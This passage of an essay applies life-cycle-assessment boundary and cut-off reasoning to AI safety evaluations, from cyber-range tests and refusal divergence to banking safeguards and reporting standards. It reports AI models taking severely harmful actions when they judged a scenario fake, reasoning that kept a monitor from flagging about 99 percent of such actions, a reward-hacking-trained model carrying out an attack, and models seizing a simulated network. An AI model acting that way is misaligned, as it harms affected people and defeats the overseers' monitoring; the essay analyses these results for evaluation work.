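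But Anthropic's earlier tests had understated the danger. Nothing in its pre-release audit pointed to misbehaviour this severe, and the audit had never included an exercise that showed mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation. The percentages are therefore a weak guide to what the models would do if they knew everything was real.

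Before the model starts, a tester can check this kind of boundary by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment.

### A company network without defenders

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI built the range to resemble a well-protected company and did not deliberately add a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

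GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The same arithmetic as for clean tests gives a lower limit on its success rate. Since 0.78¹² is about 0.05, the rate on this network is at least 78 percent at 95 percent confidence. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern, and the larger uncertainty is how the network differs from a real one. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main differences, and most but not all of them make the attack easier:

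| Difference from a real attack | Likely effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| No security team or incident response | Too high |
| A configuration error let the models skip an early stage | Too high |
| The developer's safeguards were off | Too high for the public product, but not for an attacker who can get around them |
| Some standard protections were off and the latest updates were missing | Too high for a well-maintained network |
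| No employees to deceive and no neglected old systems | Probably too low |
| No human helping the model, and a limited budget | Too low |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

An evaluator can't add these effects up, because nobody has measured most of them. Even the effect of defenders varies. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA staged attacks on two real critical infrastructure organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the attackers eventually gained extensive control at both organisations (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). Lowering the risk estimate by a fixed amount for having a security team would have been wrong for at least one of them.

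AISI's result is strong evidence that these models can find a route through a hardened network on their own, but much weaker evidence about how often they would succeed against a particular bank. Repeating the test on the same network with a security team defending it would reduce that uncertainty more than another 12 runs without one.

### Injury crashes per mile

Waymo's driverless taxis have been in use long enough to measure harm directly. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The functional unit is a mile of driving, which is close to the service passengers want. The boundary is wide, since a crash counts whether the cause was the software, a sensor or another driver.

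It is hard to find a human crash rate that is comparable to a robotaxi company's. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive equally far on each, so their average is 2.5. A robotaxi company that drives only in the city and has two crashes per million miles has a crash rate 20 percent below this average, but 50 percent below that of people on the same streets. If it drove only on freeways, the same rate would be twice that of people. Weather, time of day and the type of car can distort the comparison in similar ways. Reporting also differs, because people don't report every minor crash, whereas a robotaxi company has recordings of its own crashes.

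The measure also leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures no one. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and if that is right, these events don't add to its injury-crash rate. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the same number of miles supports a weaker conclusion about deaths.

### Models that other people have trained further

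Waymo controls its own cars, but people other than the developer may fine-tune a language model to improve its answers or remove its refusals. The developer's test results then apply to a different model from the one in use.

In the AgentBoundary results, the uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B was less safe than the original but completed far more of the legitimate tasks that looked risky, so a company might choose it for a good reason.

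Anthropic also found a loss of safety in a simplified simulation of an attack on another company. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38 percent of runs. Researchers had deliberately trained that version in environments that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a good score). They had not set out to teach it this attack, so testing a modified model only for the intended change may miss the worst effects. Judging by the error bar on the 38 percent, that version had about 50 runs. If each production model had as many, seeing no attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

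Further training can also make a model safer. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises that reward respecting limits. The copy's reasoning was then less biased than the released model's, with a median score of 2 compared with 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased.

If the bank fine-tunes its assistant, it should repeat the safety tests as well as testing whether the answers improved. The developer of a model with published weights can't make everyone who fine-tunes it repeat the safety tests. But the developer can fine-tune the model in several likely ways before release and report the worst result, although other people may find a worse one.

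### What incident databases and usage logs miss

Incident databases collect reports of harm from the news, companies and the public. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, including failures that no tester imagined. They are much less useful for learning how often it goes wrong. The number of incidents in a database is roughly

I = N × r × s

where N is the number of times people used the system, r is the rate of harm, and s is the share of harms that someone notices and reports. A database supplies I but usually neither N nor s. If use grows tenfold while the rate of harm halves, the number of reports will rise fivefold even though each use has become safer. Reports can also rise because a famous case has made people look for others.

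Companies know more about exposure, but they too can count only the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including fraud and surveillance. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

Searching a complete set of logs is also difficult. Anthropic's first search for incidents like those in its cybersecurity tests covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A later search filtered about 481 million transcripts down to 9.2 million for closer review and found no others as severe. In the most serious incident, one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the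 systems as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Privacy rules limit what companies can study. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the coding agent and from other companies' software. The rates they measured in production therefore best represent ordinary chat, and some of the riskiest tool use may be in the traffic they excluded. Outside researchers usually can't get even the filtered conversations.

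Most logs also end with the conversation. A company whose chatbot gives medical advice rarely learns what the patient did next, which is one reason to run trials with people. The bank can learn more by matching its assistant's tool calls with payments that customers later dispute, but it will still miss wrong payments when customers don't check their statements.

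## Estimating what an AI safety evaluation leaves out

The bank can match tool calls with disputed payments only after release, so it has to decide whether to release the assistant without that data and with only some layers of the system tested. An LCA analyst in this position combines detailed data on the main processes with coarse data on the rest. An evaluator can do something similar, although the arithmetic is different and the coarse data are much worse.

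### A procedure for nested boundaries

1. State the claim, choose a unit such as a year of use, and set a limit on the harm above which the bank will not release the system.
2. Run the same cases at each boundary, starting with the model alone and adding one layer at a time.
3. For each case, record whether the result got better or worse at each step.
4. Make a coarse estimate, with a range, for any layer that is too expensive to test.
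5. Stop when no plausible result from a further layer could change the decision.

The four levels that Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish can serve as boundaries, since each adds things that a test at the level below cannot detect. The third step requires results for individual cases because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a total.

The limit has to come first, or the evaluator may choose one that the system happens to meet. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a method for turning test results into release decisions that includes this rule. It treats a claim about a failure rate as supported only if the evaluator fixed the threshold before testing and the upper confidence limit is no higher than the threshold. Srivastava splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

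E(L) = P(F) × P(H | F) × E(S | H, F)

Here F is a failure, H is harm that follows from it despite the safeguards, and S is the severity of that harm. Ordinary tests estimate the first factor. To estimate the second, testers have to cause failures deliberately and count how many the safeguards stop. Estimating the third requires evidence about consequences, such as the size of the payments. The formula leaves out misuse and any harm the assistant does while working as intended, such as talking customers into loans they can't afford, so those need separate estimates.

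Small tests can make a safeguard look better than it is. In a hypothetical example of Srivastava's, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The rate falls from 30 percent to 1.25 percent, so the safeguard seems to prevent 96 percent of the harm. A cautious evaluator would divide the upper confidence limit for the rate with the safeguard by the lower limit for the rate without it. That ratio is 0.41, which supports a claim that the safeguard prevents at least 59 percent of the harm.

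The fourth step relies on assumptions that the evaluator should write down. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list several that safety arguments often leave unstated. One is that if a model fails a test task, it would also fail the real, more dangerous task. This assumption is false if there is an easier way to cause the same harm. They argue that unless such assumptions are justified, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

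### How many unsafe calls a chat test misses

The figures that Gupta and colleagues published are enough to calculate how much a chat test misses. Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in chat, D the conditioned divergence, and U the share of all harmful requests that lead to an unsafe call with tools. Requests that the model refuses in chat but acts on with tools make up R × D of the total. As a share of all the requests that lead to an unsafe call, they are

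M = R × D / U

For Qwen3-14B, M is 0.753 × 0.519 / 0.544, or about 72 percent. Nearly three quarters of its unsafe calls came from requests that it had passed in the chat test. These are the results for all five models with ordinary prompting, converted into approximate numbers out of 384 harmful requests:

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Share missed by the chat test (M) |
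|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 95 | 209 | 150 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 111 | 67 | 60% |
| Command R 7B | 128 | 43 | 25 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 141 | 66 | 32 | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 217 | 136 | 48 | 35% |

This share is the closest counterpart to LCA's truncation error, but the chat test can also be too pessimistic. Command R failed to refuse 128 requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 43. Gemma and Mistral also made unsafe calls on fewer requests than they failed to refuse in chat. For these three models, the chat test still missed between 35 and 58 percent of the requests that led to unsafe calls, so comparing only the totals could make the test look more cautious than it was. The totals are only roughly comparable, because a failure to refuse in chat is not the same harm as an unsafe call.

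M is a poor way to rank models because it depends heavily on how often a model refuses. If refusals in chat were unrelated to tool use, M would equal the refusal rate. Qwen comes close, with an M of 72 percent and a refusal rate of 75 percent. Mistral has the lowest M largely because it refused only 44 percent of the requests. Command R's figure is uncertain because it is based on only 43 requests. The tool versions were also worded differently, so M does not measure the effect of the tools alone.

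### From a chat test to a release decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the bank will release its assistant only if it expects fewer than 100 unauthorised transfers a year. It expects fraudsters to make 50,000 attempts a year through the assistant. The payment system blocks suspicious transfers, and customers get an alert and have an hour to cancel any transfer that goes through.

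| Boundary | What the bank learns (range) | Unauthorised transfers a year (range) | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The assistant agrees to 0.05% of fraudulent requests (0.01–0.1%) | 25 (5–50) | Yes |
| Tools | With tools, it attempts 10% of the transfers (8–12%) | 5,000 (4,000–6,000) | No |
| Safeguards | The payment system misses 5% of those attempts (3–8%) | 250 (120–480) | No |
| Users | Customers fail to cancel 20% of the transfers that get through (10–30%) | 50 (12–144) | Probably |
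| Yearly exposure | Fraudsters could make anywhere from 30,000 to 100,000 attempts | 50 (7–288) | Unclear |

The decision changes from yes to no when the bank adds tools to the evaluation, and back to a tentative yes when it adds customers. The chat estimate of 25 is near the final 50 only by luck. The chat test provided no evidence that the bank's safety depends on the payment system and the alerts. If a manager later removed the alerts to make payments faster, the expected number would rise to 250.

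The last range is wide because one end is the product of all the most favourable values and the other is the product of all the least favourable ones. A simulation can give a more realistic range by repeatedly drawing a value for each step, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does. Suppose each range in the table is a 90 percent interval, the errors are unrelated, and the uncertainty is log-normal, meaning symmetrical when measured in multiples. The total then has a 90 percent interval of about 17 to 120, with a 9 percent chance of exceeding the limit. The bank might accept that risk, but the calculation has a more serious problem.

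### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the bank measured how often customers cancel by showing them a random sample of fraudulent transfers. Multiplying 5 percent by 20 percent then assumes that transfers the payment system misses are no more likely than others to fool a customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that multiplying the miss rates of several layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. A fraudster who imitates the customer's landlord may well get past both the payment system and the customer.

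Srivastava recommends using bounds unless someone has demonstrated independence. If two safeguards fail with probabilities a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

If the payment system fails to stop 5 percent of attempts and customers fail to catch 20 percent, both could fail together in 0 to 5 percent of attempts, or between 0 and 250 unauthorised transfers a year. At the upper end, customers catch nothing that the payment system missed. Assuming that the failures were independent replaced this range with a single figure of 50, which happened to be below the limit.

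The bank can solve this by measuring how often customers miss fraudulent transfers that got past the payment system. With the other estimates unchanged, the bank stays within the limit if customers miss no more than 40 percent of them. It could test customers on 50 such transfers. If they missed 10, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the miss rate would be about 32 percent, which is below 40 percent. Collecting the 50 transfers would take about 10,000 fraudulent requests, since the assistant attempts a tenth of the requested transfers and the payment system misses a twentieth of those. Testers could save time by writing transfers designed to pass the payment system's checks, though real fraudsters might write different ones.

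There is good evidence that supposedly independent software components fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that different people wrote to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in five languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that code from different models also tended to fail the same tests, and that a majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. It also cites evidence that more capable models make more correlated errors. A bank that uses one language model to check another should therefore expect both to miss some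 of the same errors.

A second safeguard can still be worthwhile. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for several layers of protection because no single technique is safe enough alone. The upper bound supports this, since two safeguards can't both fail more often than the better one fails. But this assumes that adding the second doesn't weaken the first, and staff may review payments less carefully once they know customers get an alert.

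Assuming that steps are independent can also make an attack look too difficult. If an attack has four steps and a model has a 50 percent chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four is 6 percent if the steps are independent, but could be as high as 50 percent if the same skill decides them all. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and conclude that most current risk models assume independence, which is "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every dependence is difficult because even ten quantities have 45 pairs. It is often easier to run the whole attack, or to estimate the chance of completing each step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

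### Coarse estimates for untested layers

The closest existing counterpart to a hybrid estimate in LCA is probably *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It uses benchmark results as evidence about a model and asks experts to judge what those results imply for each step of an attack. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a given coding task is the hardest one its model can solve. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. One risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

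The researchers checked the baseline estimates by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is some evidence against large errors in the estimates, but the check involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

Models of this kind can include a "leak" term for the chance that harm occurs by a route nobody thought of, but the researchers set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they may have missed some routes. In LCA, an analyst can at least use an input-output table to estimate a value for unknown inputs. Jackson and colleagues note that many AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. The bank can reject the assistant if the lower bound is above its limit, but it can't approve the assistant just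 because the bound is below the limit, since the actual risk may be higher.

Incident reports are another source of coarse data, but averaging them can repeat LCA's aggregation error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that financial assistants perform 90 percent of their tasks with read-only access and cause one incident per million of those tasks. In the other 10 percent they can move money, and they cause 50 incidents per million. The average is

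(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 50) = 5.9 incidents per million tasks

The average is almost six times too high for a read-only assistant and more than eight times too low for one that moves money. For the read-only assistant, it is further from the truth than zero would be, as the agriculture average was for corn in the popcorn example. Splitting the data by what the assistant can do would fix this case, but the incident reports often lack the necessary detail.

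Gringras's results show that adjusting for a scaffold's average effect can make a prediction worse, even with careful test data. Map-reduce lowered safety by an average of 7.3 points across all models and benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator predicts how well a model resists sycophancy under map-reduce by subtracting 7.3 points from its score when called directly. Llama 4 Maverick scored 11.0 percent when called directly, so the prediction would be 3.7 percent. Its actual score under map-reduce was 29.8 percent, so the adjustment would increase the error from 18.8 to 26.1 points. For Opus 4.6, the same adjustment would reduce the error from 16.8 to 9.5 points.

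The confidence interval for that average is only 6.4 to 8.1 points because Gringras had so many answers. An evaluator who used it as the range for a single model would be far too confident, because that range should cover the spread between individual systems.

Coarse data may be more useful for choosing what to test next, which is how Ward and colleagues suggest using input-output tables. Even if the bank can't estimate from incident reports how often customers lose money, a cluster of cases in which customers ignored alerts would be a good reason to test the alerts.

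### When to stop testing

Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that information has no value if it cannot change a decision, which is the principle behind the stopping rule. In one of their examples, an attacker thinks that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B 60 percent. Further research could change the estimate for A to 25 or 35 percent and for B to 40 or 80 percent. B remains the better plan in every case, so the research has no value to the attacker, even though it would make the predictions more accurate.

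An evaluator can estimate the range of final outcomes by multiplying the current estimate by the lowest and highest shares that all the remaining layers might plausibly let through together. After testing the tools, the bank expects 5,000 unauthorised transfers a year. If the payment system and the customers might together let through between 0.2 and 10 percent of these, the final number could be between 10 and 500 a year. This range includes the limit of 100, so the bank needs more tests. If the two would let through at least 3 percent even on optimistic assumptions, the final number would be at least 150, and the bank could reject the assistant immediately.

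The rule can also justify ending an evaluation early and approving the system. An assistant without access to any payment tool cannot make an unauthorised transfer, so more tests of its wording would not change that conclusion. Those tests could still affect a different decision, such as whether to let it give loan advice.

A small change from the last layer is not a good reason to stop adding layers. In life cycle assessment (LCA), contributions eventually shrink from one tier to the next, so an analyst can estimate how much remains. The bank's estimate, by contrast, went from 25 to 5,000, then to 250 and 50, and that sequence gives no basis for predicting how much the next layer will change it.

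If the decision is still open, the bank should usually test whichever layer contributes most to the uncertainty. The highest plausible value is 3.3 times the lowest for the number of fraud attempts, 3 times for the customers, 2.7 times for the payment system and only 1.5 times for the tool calls. More tool-call tests are probably the cheapest option but would reduce the uncertainty the least. Finding out whether the two safeguards fail together would help more, because the answer alone could move the estimate from 50 to 250.

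### Where the LCA analogy breaks down

In a standard LCA, twice as many carrier bags have twice the footprint, and the contributions of different processes add up. AI harms also add up across separate scenarios. The expected loss from fraud plus the expected loss from privacy leaks is the expected loss from both, even if the two tend to happen together, provided nobody counts the same loss twice. Within a single scenario, however, the harm one layer prevents depends on how the other layers behave. A payment system that stops 95 percent of forbidden transfers prevents 4,750 a year if the assistant attempts 5,000, but only 95 if it attempts 100. An evaluator therefore can't measure the harm the payment system prevents with one assistant and reuse that number for another.

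An attacker may also respond to a risk assessment, whereas a steelworks doesn't change its emissions in response to an analyst's report. Brown and Cox give the example of a defender protecting two cities. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in both. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends concentrating the defences on the city B targets.

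Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the defences saves an average of (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000. The conventional analysis led to the worse choice because it ignored what the attacker could learn.

The bank has the same problem when it estimates the payment system's miss rate from last year's fraud. Suppose 95 percent of attempts used a method the system misses 1 percent of the time, and 5 percent used one it misses half the time. The average miss rate is about 3.5 percent, but it would rise to 50 percent if all the fraudsters switched to the second method. The bank should therefore also report the miss rate for the worst method it knows about. Jackson and colleagues observe that most risk models describe a fixed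 attack on a fixed defence, even though both sides adapt within a single attack and from month to month.

There is also no input-output table of AI harms. Statisticians can build such a table for a whole economy because businesses keep accounts of what they buy. Most harmful answers leave no comparable record, and even after a known cyberattack it can be hard to tell how much an AI system contributed. Jackson and colleagues expect the comparison with attacks that don't use AI to become harder as attackers adopt AI in less obvious ways. Without a table of harms, nobody can estimate what share of the total harm an evaluation has missed. The chat test missed 72 percent of Qwen's unsafe calls in a test with tools, but that test is itself incomplete.

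### Cut-offs for rare but severe harms

Suppose one fault causes a bank to misdirect a thousand £100 payments every year, and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of sending out £100 million. Both have an expected loss of £100,000 a year. A cut-off rule based only on expected loss would treat them alike, even though the bank can easily refund the first and the second could threaten its survival. ISO's environmental criterion deals with a similar problem in life cycle assessment (LCA).

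An AI evaluator could leave a layer untested only if two conditions hold. First, all the omitted layers together should plausibly contribute no more than a small share of the limit, perhaps 5 percent. Second, no failure in an omitted layer should be able to cause severe or irreversible harm, however unlikely the failure seems. For the most extreme cases, the evaluator could use a legal threshold. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The bank would need a much lower threshold.

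Srivastava judges severity before giving credit for any safeguards. This makes sense for a cut-off because the omitted layer may be the safeguard that keeps the harm small. Srivastava also asks for at least one stress scenario for each serious harm. A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event without assigning it a probability. For the bank, one could be a faulty model update that affects every customer on the same afternoon. Simulated averages can miss such events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so it probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

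In aviation, the acceptable frequency of a failure has long depended on its severity. The same work cites a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could not confirm such a rate, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure. The bank can't run that many tests either, but it can limit the severity of a failure. If the payment system lets the assistant send at most £1 million an hour, and staff can always switch it off within two hours, the bank can lose at most £2 million. This limit holds whatever the model does, as long as the cap and the switch work, so these are the parts that most need testing.

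### What remains untested

The nested tests are the best-supported part of the procedure, since several studies have run the same requests at two boundaries, and calculating M requires only arithmetic. The rest is more speculative. Srivastava states that nobody has empirically validated any part of R-BED. Jackson and colleagues note that researchers can't check models of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. No data support the 5 percent cut-off, which is only a suggestion.

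It is also unclear whether filling a gap with a coarse estimate usually makes an AI evaluation more accurate. In life cycle assessment (LCA), hybrid estimates work best when the gaps consist of many small services, because the errors partly cancel. AI evaluations may have only a few large gaps, such as an untested safeguard or an unknown number of attackers, so there is less reason to expect the errors to cancel.

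Researchers could test whether estimating a missing layer is more accurate than leaving it out by using systems whose layers they have already measured. They would hide the result for one layer, ask evaluators to estimate it from coarse data, and compare the resulting error with the error from omitting the layer. Repeating this across many systems would show which kinds of gap are worth filling with estimates. The test would work for common failures such as forbidden tool calls, but not for harms too rare to measure.

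## Setting boundary rules in standards and reports

The bank has so far chosen its own boundary and cut-off. If every evaluator does this, each result may be defensible, but readers will struggle to compare them, and a company that wants a good result can look for a boundary that gives one. Writers of environmental standards have had this problem for decades and have tried both strict and loose rules.

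### Fixed percentages and professional judgement

ISO 14044 leaves the cut-off percentages to the analyst. Several standards for particular uses fix them instead:

| Standard | What it covers | What an analyst may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| PAS 2050 (2011) | Carbon footprints of goods and services | Sources of up to 1 percent of expected emissions each, and 5 percent in total |
| EN 15804 (2019 revision) | Construction products | Where data are missing, inputs of up to 1 percent of a process's mass and energy use, and 5 percent in total for each part of the life cycle |
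| EU Product Environmental Footprint (2021) | Products in general | Up to 3 percent in total, by material and energy flows and overall environmental impact |

In the product with sixty small flows, each 0.8 percent of its footprint, an analyst could drop six flows under PAS 2050 but only three under a 3 percent limit. Under EN 15804, the number would depend on the flows' mass and energy, not on their emissions.

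Judgement can be better than a fixed percentage because a percentage suits some products and not others, and a mass limit can miss a light but toxic additive. But manufacturers often pay for the studies of their own products, and an auditor can check a number more easily than an argument, which favours fixed percentages. The general standard still relies on judgement, while standards for labels and product comparisons have mostly moved to percentages.

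### Biofuels and land use elsewhere

A percentage can't determine which effects belong to a product. If farmers sell maize for fuel, less is available for food. Prices rise, and farmers elsewhere may clear forest or grassland to grow more, which releases carbon. *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?* (Gillenwater, 2023) uses ethanol as an example of how comparing two products' supply chains can mislead. The cleared land is in neither supply chain, even though switching from petrol to ethanol helped cause the clearing.

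Counting emissions from land clearing can change which fuels qualify for support. Suppose petrol emits 90 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule, and a law supports fuels that emit at least 50 percent less. A biofuel with supply-chain emissions of 40 grams per megajoule emits 56 percent less than petrol, so it qualifies. If land clearing adds 20 grams, the reduction is only 33 percent and the biofuel no longer qualifies.

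In 2008, Timothy Searchinger and colleagues estimated that American corn ethanol would nearly double greenhouse gas emissions over 30 years, instead of cutting them by 20 percent. Many environmental groups wanted regulators to count emissions from land clearing. Biofuel producers objected that they had no control over farmers on other continents and that the economic models were too uncertain.

A 2007 US law already required the Environmental Protection Agency to include significant indirect emissions when checking whether fuels met the law's targets. The agency's 2009 draft estimated that soybean biodiesel would cut emissions by about 22 percent, well short of the 50 percent it needed. The agency then revised its land-use modelling and other data, and its final rule a year later put the cut at 57 percent, which meant the fuel qualified. Both estimates used the same boundary, so fixing the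 boundary in law did not end the dispute over the size of the emissions.

The European Union left indirect land-use change out of each fuel's score and restricted the riskiest fuels directly. In 2015 it capped the crop-based fuel that countries could count towards their renewable energy targets at 7 percent of the energy used in transport. In 2019 it put palm oil in a high-risk class whose contribution must fall to zero by 2030. In 2025 Congress narrowed the American boundary for the clean fuel tax credit by excluding indirect land-use change from the test of which fuels qualify, starting with fuel produced in 2026.

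The dispute is still open after almost two decades, partly because the two sides are answering different questions, one about a producer's share of existing emissions and the other about the effect of a policy. AI evaluators could have a similar argument about displaced harm. If a bank's new safeguard drives fraudsters to a competitor, the bank's losses fall but total fraud may not.

### Emissions in a company's value chain

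Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions usually follow the GHG Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and a business council convene. It divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from the company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its value chain, including suppliers and customers. According to ESG Today's *GHG Protocol Outlines Proposed Changes to Scope 3 Reporting Standard*, Scope 3 typically makes up the vast majority of a company's footprint and is the hardest part to measure because the company doesn't directly control it.

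Under Scope 3, more than one company counts the same emissions. Suppose a steelworks emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide while making steel for a carmaker, and a taxi firm buys the cars. The steelworks reports the 100 tonnes under Scope 1, and the carmaker and the taxi firm each report them under Scope 3. Adding up the three companies' reports would give 300 tonnes.

Gillenwater considers this a basic flaw and wants rules that assign each tonne to only one company, which would make industry totals meaningful. But counting the emissions three times does no harm if the aim is to find everyone who could reduce them, since the carmaker can choose cleaner steel and the taxi firm can keep its cars for longer. It becomes a problem when someone adds the reports together, or when two companies both claim credit for the same reduction.

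Companies also cover different parts of the value chain. The current standard, from 2011, requires them to account for all Scope 3 emissions but allows them to leave out activities if they disclose and justify the exclusions. Some have left out whole categories, saying these were insignificant or that they had little influence over them. Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* (2026) points out that two companies in the same sector with similar operations can report different totals.

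GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) proposes that companies must report at least 95 percent of their required Scope 3 emissions, whether or not they have much influence over them. The working group considered thresholds from 80 to 100 percent, as well as keeping the current wording, and 87 percent supported the proposal.

A company would need to estimate the total every year to show that it has left out no more than 5 percent. The working group discussed the objection that a company might as well report everything once it has estimated it. But the estimate can be rough, which leaves more time for measuring the large sources properly. The draft allows a rough estimate even where the company has better data, although the group may reconsider this. Suppose a company reports 950 tonnes and roughly estimates the rest at 45, which is 4.5 percent of the total. If the rest is really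 120 tonnes, the company has left out 11 percent and still followed the rule.

The 95 percent also applies only to required emissions. The draft adds a category for activities that a company earns money from but never buys, sells or owns, such as the deals a broker arranges, and makes nearly all of it optional. Optional emissions don't enter the 5 percent calculation, and companies would report them separately. A broker could therefore meet the 95 percent requirement while reporting very little of the emissions from the deals it arranges.

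All of this could still change. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), the Scope 3 rules will become part of a single standard developed jointly with ISO. Public consultation should start in the second quarter of 2027, and publication should follow in late 2028. More than 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or plan to adopt, disclosure rules that refer to the existing corporate standard, so the new one could affect many companies.

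A separate dispute over forest carbon shows how much is at stake in writing such rules. In August 2026, Accounting Today's *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026) reported that a WRI scientist had resigned amid disagreement over how the GHG Protocol counts forest carbon. *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?* (Aronoff, 2026) describes accusations of industry capture and the resignations of two researchers. In October, a coalition of civil society groups called for safeguards against conflicts of interest in corporate standards, and WRI (2026) welcomed the call. The accusations are a reason for AI standard-setters to publish who proposed each exclusion, though they don't show that the forest rules are wrong.

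### Comparable results and complete results

Gillenwater argues that making life cycle assessment more comprehensive made its results harder to compare. The further analysts follow a supply chain, the more choices they make, and two careful analysts will make different ones. The GHG Protocol began as a way for companies to find their own emissions, so flexible boundaries did little harm at first, but investors and regulators now use the same reports to compare companies. In 2010 the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects these reports, drafted a plan to make them more comparable. It dropped the plan because stakeholders generally opposed losing the freedom to set their own boundaries.

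That freedom is valuable partly because it can make a company look better. A retailer that sells its lorries and hires a delivery firm moves those emissions from Scope 1 to Scope 3. If it reports only Scopes 1 and 2, its reported footprint shrinks even though the same lorries still drive the same routes.

In AI safety evaluations, either a narrow or a wide boundary can make a model look safer. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B looked safer in chat and Command R 7B looked safer with tools, so their developers would prefer to publish different results. Always requiring the wider test, with tools, would stop Qwen's developer from hiding a problem but help Command R's developer hide one. It is safer to require evaluators to fix the boundary before they see any results, and to publish the results for every boundary they tested.

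### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments to help model developers comply. According to the European Commission, this chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, as CSET notes, and developers may show that they comply in another way. The model rules apply from August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

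The chapter covers models and not AI systems, but it requires developers to consider the software that others may foreseeably put around a model. Evaluations must at least match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. They must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, so a developer worried about expert hackers can't rely on a test with a poorly built scaffold.

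A developer has to consider the integrations it plans and any that it knows others already use for similar models. Limiting the requirement to known integrations is reasonable, since nobody can test an unknown product, but it gives developers a slight incentive not to ask customers what they have built.

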